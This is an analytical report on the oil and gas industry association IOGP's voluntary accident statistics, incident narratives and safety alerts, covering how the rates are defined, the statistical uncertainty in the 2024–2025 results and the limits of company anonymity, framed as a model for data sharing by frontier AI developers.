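# Voluntary safety data sharing in the oil and gas industry: the IOGP statistics and alerts, and whether frontier AI developers could do the same

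## The association and the safety records it keeps

The International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (IOGP) is a London-based trade association for companies that explore for and extract oil and gas. The industry calls this work "upstream" to distinguish it from refining and sales. IOGP has over 90 members, including large international oil companies, government-owned national oil companies, smaller independent producers, service companies, and other industry associations. IOGP says its members meet over 40% of the world's demand for oil and gas, so companies outside the association supply perhaps half or more.

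IOGP has collected accident figures from its members every year since 1985. Submission is voluntary and not a condition of membership, according to the introduction to its report on the 2025 data (IOGP, 2026). IOGP also publishes companies' written accounts of fatal accidents, without naming the companies, so that others can learn from them.

This raises the questions of why competing companies voluntarily share unflattering records and whether frontier AI developers could do the same. These developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also compete fiercely, and a serious accident at one of them could harm people well outside it, but their industry is far younger and has no accident record of comparable length.

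### From the E&P Forum to IOGP

The association began in London in August 1974 as the Oil Industry International Exploration and Production Forum, or E&P Forum. It had 14 members at the start, according to Bøe's *A legacy of safety*, a history that a group of offshore safety regulators commissioned from a Norwegian energy journalist in 2012. Membership had reached about 60 by the time Kit Armstrong, who worked for Chevron's overseas business, described the forum to an audience of lawyers in *International Oil and Gas Exploration and Production Industry Trade Organizations* (1997). Armstrong wrote that most members were private and state-owned oil companies, from developing and developed countries. Bøe puts the number above 70 in 2012, even though mergers had removed several potential members.

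The association has changed its name twice. The European Directory of Marine Organisations' *International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (OGP)* profile dates the first change to 1999, when the forum became the International Association of Oil and Gas Producers and took the initials OGP. Petroleum Africa (2014) reported that it adopted the initials IOGP in November 2014, along with a new logo and website. The accident statistics since 1985 are a single series published under all three names.

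Accounts differ on what the founders wanted. According to Armstrong, the industry needed a better way to talk to regulators at the international level. The forum's long-standing mission statement supports this, since all four of its aims concern regulators and other authorities. Graham Henley, IOGP's chief executive at its fiftieth anniversary, gave Energy Voice a more practical explanation. Companies were moving into the northern North Sea and other harsh waters, and the first committees dealt with weather forecasting and the design of offshore structures.

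Both can be true, since the people who negotiate with governments are seldom the people who design platforms. The timing suggests that the first purpose was there from the start. In November 1975, little more than a year after the founding, the United Nations' shipping agency gave the forum consultative status, which lets an outside body attend the agency's meetings and submit documents. The agency's resolution, IMCO's *Relations with Non-Governmental International Organizations* (1975), lists the forum among several newly admitted trade bodies, including the drilling contractors' association.

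Neither account describes accident statistics as part of the original plan. Energy Voice links the later focus on safety to the dangers of the North Sea, where oil workers were ten times as likely to die as coal miners, according to a 1975 British Medical Association report. The link is plausible but weak, because data collection did not begin until ten years after the report, and conditions in the North Sea alone do not explain why the companies chose to count accidents worldwide.

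### A lobby that also keeps records

IOGP openly argues the industry's case. In a profile for the European Union, written when it was called OGP, the association divided its work into advocacy towards international legislators and regulators and technical co-operation on health, safety, environment and engineering. Its priorities in Brussels at the time included gas market rules, emissions trading and liability for environmental damage. Today IOGP Europe calls itself the association's "European advocacy arm" and represents around 30 companies that produce 70% of the EU's oil and gas.

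It is normal for one association to both lobby and compile safety records. Armstrong, writing about environmental work, listed lobbying, sharing good practice and comparing companies' performance among the typical activities of trade associations. He also counted credibility with governments and the public among the benefits. An association with decent figures can lobby more persuasively, so the two roles support each other up to a point. They can also conflict, because the body that compiles the accident record has an interest in how the industry looks to its regulators.

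Armstrong also acknowledged that when an association publishes a code of practice, it in effect defines good practice. Governments can then write the code into law, campaigners can measure companies against it, and people suing a company for damages can use its failure to follow the code as evidence. This applies to companies outside the association as well as to members. He advised companies to join because only participants can influence what the association publishes, a reason based more on self-interest than generosity. Sharing accident data carries a similar risk, since outsiders can also use a published average against a company.

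The association cannot force companies to work safely. Bøe quotes an anonymous company representative on what can happen when firms bid for work on a well. At one stage of the job, the crew has to remove the blowout preventer, the stack of valves that can seal the well in an emergency. Good practice is to put two plugs down the hole first. A rival gambles that one will be enough and offers a faster, cheaper job. If neither the client nor the regulator notices, the rival may win the contract, and the firm that lost will be tempted to do the same in its next bid. The representative said trade associations have little or no chance to check such bids, and can recommend standards but cannot compel members to follow them. In his view, the industry depends on regulators to keep competition from making it less safe, although people in it do not like to say so.

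### Why the regulators organised too

Regulators had their own difficulties with an industry that cooperated across borders. This account of the early 1990s comes from Bøe, whose book the regulators commissioned, so it gives their side. Companies had been exchanging information internationally since the 1970s, while each national regulator developed its rules largely alone and knew little about those elsewhere. A company could therefore ask why one country prohibited what another allowed, and point out that strict rules cost money and that it could invest in other countries. Bøe writes that the industry pursued a "lowest-common-denominator strategy" and usually attacked the most demanding regimes. Regulators who could not check the companies' comparisons were put on the defensive.

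The countries around the North Sea acted first, setting up the North Sea Offshore Authorities Forum in 1988 on the initiative of Magne Ognedal, who headed the safety division of the Norwegian regulator. Its members could ask each other whether a company had described a neighbour's rules accurately, and reject the description if it had not. According to Bøe, the companies then began to cite the United States instead.

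The next invitation came from Thomas Gernhofer of the US Minerals Management Service, who had concluded that if the industry collaborated internationally, the authorities had to as well. He faxed his counterparts in Norway, Britain, Canada and Australia, who all planned to be in Houston in May 1994 for an oil industry exhibition, and proposed an informal meeting. The Australian dropped out at the last minute. The other four talked for a couple of hours in a hotel and agreed that offshore regulators across the world should work together. The new body took its name from the heading on Gernhofer's fax, "International Regulators' Forum".

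It is hard to judge from this alone how far the companies really set out to play regulators off against each other. Armstrong, writing from inside the industry, describes no such tactics, but he confirms the main point, that the E&P Forum existed to influence international regulation. In response, the regulators copied the companies and began to exchange information, rather than asking for new powers over them.

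The forum stayed small. By 2012 it covered ten countries and had no board, permanent employees or secretariat (an office that runs an organisation's day-to-day business). IOGP does have a secretariat, whose staff receive the members' accident data. Bøe reports that the regulators had once seen the industry associations more or less as opponents, but by 2012 worked well with them.

### Statistics, narratives and alerts

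An operator is the company that runs a field or an installation, such as a production platform, and contractors are the firms that work for it. Contractors do much of the dangerous work. Members of the drilling contractors' association, for instance, own most of the world's active drilling rigs. IOGP therefore asks each operator to report its contractors' hours and injuries along with its own. If a member of a drilling crew dies on an operator's field, the death belongs in that operator's figures even though a contractor employed the worker.

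The annual statistics, the oldest of the records, go back to 1985. They cover operations on land and at sea worldwide. Operators report deaths, injuries that kept someone off work, injuries that restricted what someone could do, and injuries that needed medical treatment. IOGP combines these with the hours worked to calculate accident rates, and breaks down the results by region, type of activity and company.

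IOGP has since added other series. It first collected data on process safety events in a 2010 trial and began reporting on them annually in 2011 (IOGP, 2019). These events are unplanned releases of oil, gas or other material from the equipment meant to hold it. Even a leak that hurts nobody can come close to causing an explosion that kills many people. Separate reports cover motor vehicle crashes, with data from 2008, and aviation accidents, with data from 2013.

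The second kind of record is the incident narrative, a company's own account of a single incident. IOGP's *Learning from events* page dates the collection of fatal incident descriptions to 1991, six years after the statistics began. For 2018, participating companies reported 31 deaths in 27 incidents. The statistics count the deaths and compare them with the hours worked, while the narratives describe what happened in each of the 27 incidents.

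The database also holds causal factors, which are standard categories for what went wrong. They let users search for a type of failure across many companies and years instead of reading one story at a time. The narratives are no longer limited to deaths. The publications on the 2025 data listed on IOGP's *Safety* page include accounts of high potential events, which are incidents that could realistically have killed someone, whether or not they did.

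A safety alert is a short notice that a company sends soon after an incident to warn others of a hazard. Alerts are the quickest of the three records, because a company can issue one long before the year's figures are ready. IOGP has invited regulators and suppliers, as well as oil companies, to submit alerts to its searchable database.

The association added a separate system for well control problems after the 2010 blowout at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 people. Steve Cromar of ConocoPhillips, who chaired its wells committee, told Bøe that it did so because investigators had found that crews on earlier wells had run into the same kind of trouble and escaped disaster. Only the people directly involved had learned from these incidents, and in many cases the news had not spread even within their own company.

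All of these records are limited to what participants send in. IOGP cautions that its process safety figures come from voluntary submissions and are not necessarily representative. Bøe gives an example from the years when regulators first tried to compare countries. The association's statistics covered only incidents that involved its own members but were published as if they described the whole US continental shelf. For one year, which he does not specify, they showed two deaths in the US part of the Gulf of Mexico, when the true number was 11.

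Even if every contributor had reported its own accidents accurately, the total would still have missed deaths at companies outside the scheme. Official records were also incomplete. American rules at the time required a company to report a gas leak only if it had caused a fatal accident. Bøe adds that reporting later became more uniform and that regulators could then compare countries using real figures. But a low death count in a voluntary record can mean either that the work was safe or that companies were missing, and readers can't tell which from the count alone.

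## How the safety rates are defined and calculated

A count of deaths depends on how many companies report and how many people work for them. Dividing the count by hours worked makes it possible to compare 2020, when members reported about 2.5 billion hours, with 2024, when they reported more than 4 billion. The rate does not correct for missing companies, because both the injuries and the hours come from companies that chose to report.

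### The four rates

In a draft of its report on the 2025 data, IOGP (2026) defines four main rates:

- Fatal accident rate (FAR) = deaths ÷ hours worked × 100 million
- Fatal incident rate (FIR) = incidents with at least one death ÷ hours worked × 100 million
- Total recordable injury rate (TRIR) = (deaths + lost work day cases + restricted work day cases + medical treatment cases) ÷ hours worked × 1 million
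- Lost time injury rate (LTIR) = (deaths + lost work day cases) ÷ hours worked × 1 million

The multipliers differ because deaths are much rarer than injuries. IOGP assumes that a person on land works about 2,000 hours a year. A FAR of 1, or one death per 100 million hours, therefore means one death a year among 50,000 full-time workers. A TRIR of 1, or one recordable injury per 1 million hours, means one recordable injury a year among 500.

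FAR and FIR differ only when an incident kills more than one person. A helicopter crash that kills ten people counts as ten deaths in FAR and one incident in FIR. FIR is therefore never higher than FAR, and dividing FAR by FIR gives the average number of deaths per fatal incident.

The injury categories depend on what the injured person could do afterwards. In a lost work day case, the person was unfit for work on at least one day after the injury, even if that day was a weekend or holiday. In a restricted work day case, the person could work but could not do all of their regular job. A medical treatment case is less serious than either but needs more than first aid. IOGP leaves out first aid cases, such as a dressing on a small cut. It includes delayed deaths, so if a fire kills one worker at once and another dies of lung damage three weeks later, the company reports both.

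TRIR counts a death the same as a wound that needed a little more than first aid. Members reported 2,783 recordable injuries for 2025, including 1,165 medical treatment cases and 52 deaths. Because deaths were less than 2% of the total, even a large change in their number hardly changes the rate.

Companies report the hours people actually worked onshore, including overtime but not leave, while for offshore work they assume a 12-hour day. Offshore workers' time off shift does not count as hours worked, even though they sleep on the installation, where a fire or explosion could kill them at night. Comparisons between onshore and offshore rates are therefore less exact than they appear when the rates are given to two decimal places.

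### From a company's records to the published figures

IOGP's *Safety data reporting user guide* (2026) sets out the definitions and scope for companies to consult before they report. IOGP published the guide in February 2026 for the 2025 data, and the results followed in June. Each company gives separate figures for each country, for its own employees and its contractors, and for onshore and offshore work. Companies also report process safety events and motor vehicle crashes through the same process.

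The company's own employees are the people on its payroll who are involved in exploration and production, including managers. Some office staff, such as those in finance, do not support any one activity, so the company enters their hours as "unspecified". That category made up about a fifth of all hours in 2025, but it also includes hours from companies that did not divide them by activity. Counting office hours is legitimate, but it lowers the rates because the industry's main dangers are outside the office.

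The contractors' figures cover anyone who works under a contract with the reporting company, including subcontractors' employees. Travel to a field site counts as company business rather than commuting, and an accident on a helicopter flight to a platform counts as offshore. The company does not include third parties, such as visitors, nearby residents and delivery drivers who have no contract with it, so deaths in a neighbouring village from a gas explosion would not raise FAR.

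Several companies often own a field together, so the same death could be counted more than once if every owner reported it. The definition of a contractor employee helps to prevent this. A drilling crew works under a contract with the operator, so the operator reports the crew's hours and injuries and its partners do not.

Suppose that the operator's own employees worked 5 million hours and its contractors 15 million. One contractor died, and there were four lost work day cases, six restricted work day cases and nine medical treatment cases. That makes 20 recordable injuries in 20 million hours, for a TRIR of 1.0. The death and the four lost work day cases give an LTIR of 0.25. The single death makes the FAR 5, several times the average for all members, and the rate will fall to zero if nobody dies the next year.

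A small company's fatal accident rate (FAR) is mostly luck, so IOGP's chart of FAR by company includes only those that reported more than 50 million hours, counting contractors' hours. A fuller table in the draft gives one small company a FAR of 38.87, which a single death in about 2.6 million hours would produce.

Some companies don't report medical treatment cases for every country, which would make TRIR look better than it should. When a company leaves them out for a country, IOGP excludes both its injuries and its hours for that country from the TRIR calculation. For 2025 this rule removed about 216 million hours, apparently all in North America. Dividing all the recordable injuries by all the hours would have given a TRIR of 0.72 instead of 0.75.

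The company also answers a self-assessment questionnaire on how closely its data match what IOGP asked for. The database runs automatic checks on the submission, and then IOGP's secretariat and the committee responsible for the data both review it. Committee members see a code in place of the company's name, so only the secretariat contacts the company with questions. If the company cannot confirm a figure that looks wrong, the secretariat may exclude it.

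These checks help catch misplaced decimal points and misunderstood definitions. They are much less likely to catch an injury that a company never recorded. The omission may not make a figure look suspicious, and the main test of a suspicious figure is whether the company that sent it confirms it.

### Tier 1 and Tier 2 process safety events

The four rates depend on somebody getting hurt, but a process safety event can be a leak that injures nobody. IOGP sorts these events into two tiers by their consequences and how much material escaped, using terms from a standard of the American Petroleum Institute, a US trade association.

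A release is a Tier 1 event, the more serious grade, if it has at least one of these results:

- a worker dies or suffers an injury that would count as a lost work day case;
- someone outside the workforce dies or has to go into hospital;
- officials order people nearby to evacuate or take shelter;
- a fire or explosion causes damage above a set cost;
- the amount released within an hour exceeds the Tier 1 threshold for that material.

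A discharge from a pressure relief device, such as a safety valve, can also qualify as Tier 1 if it is large enough and creates a danger. Tier 2 covers releases that fall short of Tier 1 but cause a recordable injury or a smaller fire, or exceed a lower threshold. The thresholds depend on the material, because a small amount of a toxic gas can be more dangerous than a much larger amount of crude oil. IOGP lists the thresholds in Report 456.

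IOGP calculates process safety rates by dividing the number of events by the hours spent on drilling and production, which were about 59% of all hours worked in 2025. A process safety rate and a FAR therefore have different denominators, even for the same companies in the same year.

The number of events and the number of deaths can also change independently. In *Monthly Reflections June 2026*, a letter to the industry, Tom Frost (2026), IOGP's director for health, safety, security and wells, wrote that fewer people died in process safety incidents in 2025 than in 2024, but the number of Tier 1 events was the same. He concluded that the year could easily have been worse. Chance partly determines whether a gas cloud ignites and who is nearby when it does, so the number of large leaks is probably a better guide to this danger than one year's deaths.

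### The results for 2024 and 2025

The *Journal of Petroleum Technology* (JPT), a trade magazine, reported that members recorded 32 deaths in 4,159 million hours in 2024. That gives a FAR of 0.77 (32 ÷ 4,159 million × 100 million), 6% lower than in 2023. The rate fell despite five more deaths than the year before because reported hours rose by 26% (JPT, 2025).

In 2025 there were 52 deaths and 7% fewer hours worked than the year before. The draft gives the hours as 3,852 million, which makes the FAR 1.35. Some of the draft's tables still have the wrong year labels, but its figures for deaths, fatal incidents and the percentage change in hours match those that Frost published in June.

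| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked (millions) | 4,159 | 3,852 |
| Deaths | 32 | 52 |
| Fatal incidents | 21 | 40 |
| FAR | 0.77 | 1.35 |
| FIR | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| TRIR | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| LTIR | 0.24 | 0.25 |

FAR rose by 75%, mostly because deaths rose by about 63%. The rest of the increase came from a fall in hours worked. Frost reported that TRIR fell by 6% and said that the industry was injuring fewer people but more severely. LTIR hardly changed.

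These results are consistent. The 20 additional deaths raised FAR sharply, but on their own they would have raised TRIR by less than 0.01, which a modest fall in minor injuries more than offset. The same thing happened among marine contractors. MarineLink's *Offshore Safety* (2026) reported that their association recorded seven deaths in 2025, up from three, while their TRIR fell.

### How much of the rise could be chance

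Fatal incidents are rare enough that their number would vary from year to year even if the work stayed equally dangerous. A common way to estimate this variation is to assume that incidents happen independently at a steady average rate. The yearly count then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. With an average of 21 incidents a year, the standard deviation is about 4.6, so a count from 12 to 30 would be unremarkable, but a count of 40 would be unusual.

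The 21 incidents in 2024 were also partly a matter of chance, so a fair comparison has to allow for uncertainty in both years. The incident rate per hour worked in 2025 was 2.06 times the rate in 2024. The uncertainty is easiest to calculate for the logarithm of this ratio, which has a standard error of √(1/21 + 1/40), or about 0.27. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 1.7. Dividing and multiplying 2.06 by this factor gives a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 3.5.

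Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole rise. If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, a difference this large in either direction would occur about one time in a hundred. But the size of the increase is very uncertain. The data are consistent with the underlying risk having risen by a fifth or having more than tripled.

The same calculation is unsuitable for deaths, because deaths in the same incident are not independent. The number of people killed in an accident may depend on how many happened to be nearby. Of the 40 fatal incidents in 2025, 35 killed one person each and the other five killed 17 in total. In 2024, one accident killed six people, and a drone strike in the Kurdistan region of Iraq killed four.

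If every death is treated as a separate event, the 95% interval for the rise in FAR is a factor of about 1.1 to 2.7, which would appear to rule out chance. Adding up the squares of the number killed in each incident allows for deaths that occur together, so that an accident with six deaths contributes 36 to the variance instead of six. Even with the least clustering that the published figures allow, the interval then becomes about 0.9 to 3.4, which includes 1, meaning no change. As evidence that the work became more dangerous, the 75% rise in FAR is therefore weaker than the rise from 21 incidents to 40.

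FAR can fall while FIR stays the same if fewer people die in each fatal incident, as happened in 2017. *Safety Performance in 2017* (2018), an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reported a 36% fall in FAR and the best performance since IOGP's records began. Deaths fell from 50 to 33, but fatal incidents rose from 29 to 30. Hours worked rose by 4%, so FIR did not change.

Small changes in deaths are even harder to interpret. Deaths fell from 31 in 2018 to 25 in 2019, and JPT's *IOGP Reports Fewer Fatalities and Injuries in 2019* called the 19% reduction in FAR "statistically valid", noting that the hours were similar. Similar hours make the comparison fairer, but the difference is still too small to distinguish from chance. Even if every death were independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of about half to a rise of more than a third.

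The comparison also depends on the choice of years. The FIR for 2024 was 0.50, the second lowest of the past ten years, so almost any ordinary year would have looked bad after it. The rate for 2025 was close to those of 2016 and 2017, which were both 1.00, and below the 1.12 of 2022. It was about 1.7 times the combined rate for 2020 to 2024 (95% interval 1.2 to 2.4), which is still a real deterioration but smaller than a doubling.

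The higher rate may also not last. Fatal incidents nearly doubled from 15 in 2021 to 29 in 2022, despite slightly fewer hours worked, and fell back to 17 in 2023. These swings are larger than expected under the Poisson assumption, so something besides chance changed from year to year, perhaps the work itself or the mix of companies reporting. Independence is also only an approximation, since one careless contractor or one faulty type of equipment can cause several accidents.

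IOGP uses a five-year rolling average to reduce the effect of any one bad year. It divides the total deaths over five years by the total hours worked, so years with more hours count for more. From 2021 to 2025 there were 164 deaths in 16,561 million hours, a FAR of 0.99. The average for the five years to 2024 was 0.83. The drawback is that a rolling average takes longer than a single-year rate to show a lasting change.

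### When the group of reporting companies changes

All these calculations assume that the data for the two years cover roughly the same operations, which is doubtful for IOGP's data. Forty-five companies reported for 2017, 48 of the 58 members that ran operations reported for 2020, according to JPT, and 58 of 71 reported for 2023. IOGP also left out Russia and Iran in 2022 and 2023 because of international sanctions.

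The 26% increase in reported work hours in 2024 is too large to be ordinary growth in the workforce. In the draft's regional figures, hours in North America almost doubled in one year, from 383 million to 756 million, and those in Asia and Australasia rose by more than half. Most of the increase must have come from companies that had not reported before, or had reported only part of their operations.

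The worldwide injury rate can change when new companies start reporting, even if safety hasn't changed. Reported rates differ greatly between regions, so more hours from a region with a low rate will reduce the worldwide figure. In 2025 TRIR was 2.21 in Europe and 0.37 in the Middle East. Some of that gap may reflect how thoroughly companies record minor injuries, since Europe's FAR was lower than the Middle East's.

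TRIR fell from 0.84 in 2023 to 0.81 in 2024, apparently because the share of hours worked in each region changed. If the hours had been spread across the seven regions as they were in 2023, the regional rates for 2024 would have produced a TRIR of about 0.85, so there was probably no improvement on a like-for-like basis.

A shift of work towards more dangerous regions did not cause the rise in FAR in 2025. Applying the same adjustment, with hours spread across regions as in 2024, gives a FAR of about 1.37 for 2025, slightly higher than the reported 1.35.

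Most of the increase, however, came from Asia and Australasia, where fatal incidents rose from two to 15, accounting for 13 of the 19 additional incidents worldwide. In the other regions combined, the incident rate rose by about 40%, with a 95% interval from a fall of around a fifth to a rise of more than 150%. This comparison needs some caution, because removing the worst region after seeing the results makes the rest look better. Still, the evidence for a general deterioration across the industry is much weaker than it appears from the worldwide total.

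The 2024 rate for Asia and Australasia was also low, with two incidents in 877 million hours, less than half the worldwide rate. Companies there may have had a lucky year followed by a terrible one, some may have reported their accidents more completely in 2025, or different companies may have contributed data. IOGP's secretariat can check by following the same companies from one year to the next, but outside readers cannot, because the codes that replace company names change every year.

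## What anonymity covers in the database

Changing the codes every year is one of several ways in which IOGP keeps companies' names apart from their results. In its guide for reporting companies, IOGP describes the data as "completely anonymized". That is too strong, because the secretariat knows which company sent what. People often use four terms here as if they meant the same thing:

- Anonymous information comes from a source that nobody knows, not even the person who receives it.
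- Confidential information comes from a source that the recipient knows and keeps secret.
- Aggregated information consists only of totals or averages for a group.
- De-identified information is an individual record, such as an account of an accident, from which someone has removed the names.

By these definitions, nothing that companies send to IOGP is anonymous. The other three terms apply at different stages.

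### Who sees the company's name

The secretariat keeps each company's name confidential, and the committee that reviews the figures sees only a code. Committee members can work for rival companies (Steve Cromar of ConocoPhillips chaired the wells committee, for instance), so without the code they would see a competitor's accident record. They may still guess which company a code represents, because companies report country by country and someone who knows the industry could recognise a rival from where it operates.

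IOGP aggregates most published figures by region or type of work. It publishes injury rates for a single country only if at least two companies reported there and their combined work hours were at least 50,000. These conditions excluded 25 of 92 countries in the 2023 data.

The minimum of two companies keeps each company's figures from outsiders, but it is too low to keep them from the other company when only two report. IOGP also publishes the hours worked in each country, so a company can multiply them by the injury rate to get the number of injuries, then subtract its own to get the other company's. Two companies reported for Congo in 2023, and each could have worked out the other's injuries there.

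Each row of the company tables gives one company's rates under a code letter instead of its name. The letters run in order of lost time injury rate (LTIR), with A for the highest, and an asterisk in the charts marks any company that had a death. A company can find its own row because it knows its own rates, and can then see how many others did better.

IOGP also names the contributors in a separate list, so participation is public. The list for 2023 gives the hours each company reported, from 377,000 at Capricorn Energy to 380 million at ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company. It also shows which kinds of data each company supplied. Four companies, including the national oil companies of India and Azerbaijan, sent no contractor data.

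### Working backwards from the rates

A reader can use the list of hours to identify a coded company. Deaths and injuries are whole numbers, so the rates in a coded row limit how many hours the company can have worked. Company J in the draft tables for 2025 is the small company with the FAR of 38.87. One death in 2.57 million hours would produce that rate, but the company's TRIR of 1.07 would then mean 2.75 recordable injuries. Two deaths would require 5.5 recordable injuries, and three would require 8.3. The smallest whole numbers that fit are four deaths and 11 recordable injuries in 10.29 million hours. Those hours also fit the company's LTIR of 0.78, which would mean eight lost time injuries. The calculation assumes that all three rates use the same hours, as they do when a company reports medical treatment cases everywhere.

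Because the FAR has two decimal places, this estimate of the hours is accurate to within about 3,000. IOGP lists the named companies' hours to the nearest thousand. Six companies reported between 10 and 11 million hours for 2023, but no two of them were within 60,000 hours of each other. A reader with both tables for the same year could therefore probably identify company J. Readers of the draft can't do this, because its list of names still has the hours for 2023 while its coded rates are for 2025.

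Few outsiders are likely to go to this much trouble, but a rival or a journalist could. The method works best on small companies that had a death. A large company's FAR usually fits many combinations of deaths and hours, and a company with no recordable injuries leaves nothing to calculate from. The very largest companies are easier to identify. One coded company had a FAR of 0.21, which implies at least 465 million hours of work, more than any contributor reported for 2023.

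Readers can identify a company's row in the table if the company publishes its own injury rates and calculates them in the same way. The 2025 table has 51 companies, which gives each of them some anonymity that a handful of AI companies would not have.

### The drone strike at Khor Mor

Some accidents are so public that removing the company's name makes little difference. On 26 April 2024 a drone hit the Khor Mor gas field in the Kurdistan region of Iraq and killed four Yemeni workers. JPT's summary of the 2024 data did not name the company, but the press already had. A report that day by the German broadcaster DW, *Iraq* (2024), mentioned Dana Gas, an energy company from the United Arab Emirates. According to the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, Dana Gas itself told the Abu Dhabi stock exchange about the deaths, and eight other contract workers had minor injuries.

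The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw added that the men had been repairing a storage tank after an earlier attack, and that Kurdish and Iraqi ministers disagreed about who was responsible for the field's air defence. *Drones and deadlock stymie Iraqi Kurdish oil and gas ambitions* (Gavin, 2024) listed all five partners in the consortium that operates the field, including Dana Gas and Crescent Petroleum.

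The reports did not reveal any partner's overall injury rate. IOGP's tables list the Kurdistan region as a separate country. Its LTIR rose from 0.14 in 2023 to 0.58 in 2024, then fell to zero in 2025. Companies reported 14.4 million hours of work there in 2023. If they worked about as many in 2024, the rate of 0.58 means about eight lost time injuries, including the four deaths. Three companies reported for the region in 2023. If the same three reported in 2024, the other injuries could have come from any of them.

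IOGP does not name the three companies, but readers can probably identify them from its tables. The 2023 hours of Crescent Petroleum, Genel Energy and Gulf Keystone add up to 14,604,000, which matches the total for the Kurdistan region and Somalia to the nearest thousand. If this is not a coincidence, Crescent reported the hours for Khor Mor that year. The press had focused on Dana Gas, whose hours are not part of the sum.

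Anonymity protects a company's overall rate better than its analysis of what went wrong. The supplement to IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* for 2024 contains the fatal incident narratives, and IOGP's data website adds the causes and corrective actions that each company put forward. Readers would recognise an account of a drone strike that killed four people in Kurdistan, even without the company's name. A company that expects this has a reason to write cautiously, and it can still keep its full internal investigation private.

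Near misses are the best protected. If a crane drops a load that hits nobody, the press is unlikely to publish a story that a reader could match with the company's account. IOGP also asks companies to choose only a few high potential events, the ones others can learn the most from, so outsiders cannot tell how many a company had.

### Deepwater Horizon

The Macondo blowout killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that exploded on 20 April 2010, according to *Analysis of past accidents in offshore oil and gas operations* (2012), by the JRC, the European Commission's research service. BP operated the well and the rig's crew worked under contract, so all 11 deaths would count in BP's figures under IOGP's current definitions. *Fatalities* (2011), published by the US offshore regulator, BOEMRE, shows 12 deaths in the Gulf for 2010, up from four in 2009.

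How the association treated the 11 deaths is less clear. According to its public summary, OGP's *Safety performance indicators* for 2010 gives results by region, function and company, but the summary does not mention the accident. If BP reported the deaths, they added about 0.3 to the combined FAR of the 42 contributing companies.

The 11 deaths in the 2010 blowout would also have made BP's row easy to find in any table of fatal accident rate (FAR) by company. Even for a company with 200 million hours worked, 11 deaths alone give a FAR of 5.5. A reader who recognised the row could then have read off any other rates that OGP published under the same code. A code therefore protects a company least in the year when the company most wants anonymity. If the codes already changed every year, as they do now, the reader could not have used the 2010 code to find BP's rates from before the blowout.

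OGP (2013) described a disaster in 2012 without naming the company. It reported 88 deaths for the year and a 27% rise in FAR, and explained that a gas leak and pipeline explosion had killed 31 people. Without those deaths, FAR would have fallen by about 18%, so OGP could hardly have explained the year's result without mentioning the explosion.

OGP was already using company codes in its report on the 2005 data, well before Deepwater Horizon. It used them again in *Safety performance indicators* (2010), which covered 2009 and came out five weeks after the explosion. Outside the database, the association has named accidents. OGP's *Deepwater Wells* (2011), a set of recommendations that followed the blowout, names both Macondo and Montara, an earlier accident in Australia.

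### What outsiders cannot find out

In the draft table for 2025, the coded companies' TRIRs range from zero to 3.00, which is four times the average. An investor can see that some companies have far higher injury rates than others, but not which ones. A driller choosing between two employers and a town deciding whether to accept a new gas plant have the same problem.

Company names would help these readers less than they might hope, because some companies record minor injuries more thoroughly than others. This probably explains much of the gap in total recordable injury rate (TRIR) between Australia, at 3.44 in 2025, and China, at 0.06. If IOGP published each company's rate under its name, the companies with the most thorough records could look the worst, and others would have a reason to record less. Deaths are harder to leave out, but differences in fatal accident rate (FAR) between small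 companies would mostly be due to chance.

No outsider can check a company's submission, which is harder to defend. IOGP and its members do not guarantee that the report is accurate. A union with its own list of injuries at one company would have no published total to compare it with. The main tables break down deaths by region, so a national regulator cannot easily compare them with its own count either.

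The published data allow a partial check on whether a death was reported, but not a broken arm or a near miss. Someone who knows about a fatal accident can see whether the operator is on the list of contributors, then look for a matching account among that year's fatal incidents. If the operator took part and the account is missing, there is good reason to ask questions.

Compulsory reporting does not necessarily give the public more detail. BOEMRE's successor, BSEE, publishes figures that let companies compare themselves with the average for US offshore waters. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that BSEE also keeps more detailed incident data that it does not publish. But BSEE can send inspectors to a platform, while IOGP's secretariat has to ask the company whether its figures are right.

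## Incident narratives, safety alerts and the rules drawn from them

An engineer can learn from another company's accident without knowing which company had it, but needs to know what happened, which rates and totals don't show. In November 2021, IOGP issued a lesson about a well that began to flow two hours after the crew had finished cementing a length of casing, the steel pipe that lines the hole. Fluid came up the annulus, the gap around the outside of the pipe. The crew kept the well under control, and if the event hurt nobody, it had no effect on any injury rate. But other crews can learn from the lesson's title alone that a well can start to flow when the cement job seems to be over.

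Statistics are better than incident accounts for deciding which hazards to prioritize. A single account cannot show whether a hazard is common, and a dramatic accident can draw attention away from hazards that kill more people in total, but one at a time. Companies still need the accounts to work out what to change.

### What a narrative contains

IOGP sorts fatal incidents by country, cause and the activity under way at the time, and records each victim's age, occupation and type of employer. The company that had the accident supplies a narrative, the corrective actions and the causal factors. It picks the factors from a standard list, which IOGP divides into people's acts, such as standing in the path of a moving object, and conditions at work, such as inadequate supervision. Reports of high potential events, which IOGP has gathered since 2000, have much the same structure.

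An account of a well accident on Toolbox, a free app run by the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, shows how much detail a company can provide. According to the Energy Institute, the crew was releasing pressure from a well without using the choke manifold, the set of valves that controls the flow. The drain tank, the rig and the circulation pump were too close together, and there was too little gas detection. The contractor had also broken its own instructions for setting up the equipment.

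The account also lists deeper causes, including unsafe habits that had come to seem normal, poor supervision, a weak safety culture and a failure to learn from similar incidents. The corrective actions include better oversight of safety-critical work and an update to the technical standard for wells. Another crew could act on the immediate causes the same day by checking its gas detectors and moving its pump. A weak safety culture is much harder to act on, because few managers would think their own site had one.

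Accounts of near misses can be just as specific. In a lesson from early 2021, gas leaked on and off around the equipment that seals a cable where it enters a well. The company classed the leak as a near miss, and IOGP published it under a title that names the equipment and the operation. Another company that uses the same equipment knows which part to inspect.

The published accounts omit the company's name and the evidence. Each company investigates its own accident, chooses the causal factors and writes the account. The accounts are short, with the 40 fatal incidents of 2025 covered in 28 pages. For a study of ten years of fatal incidents, described below, IOGP's analysts had to drop 38 of 412 incidents because the companies had not provided enough information.

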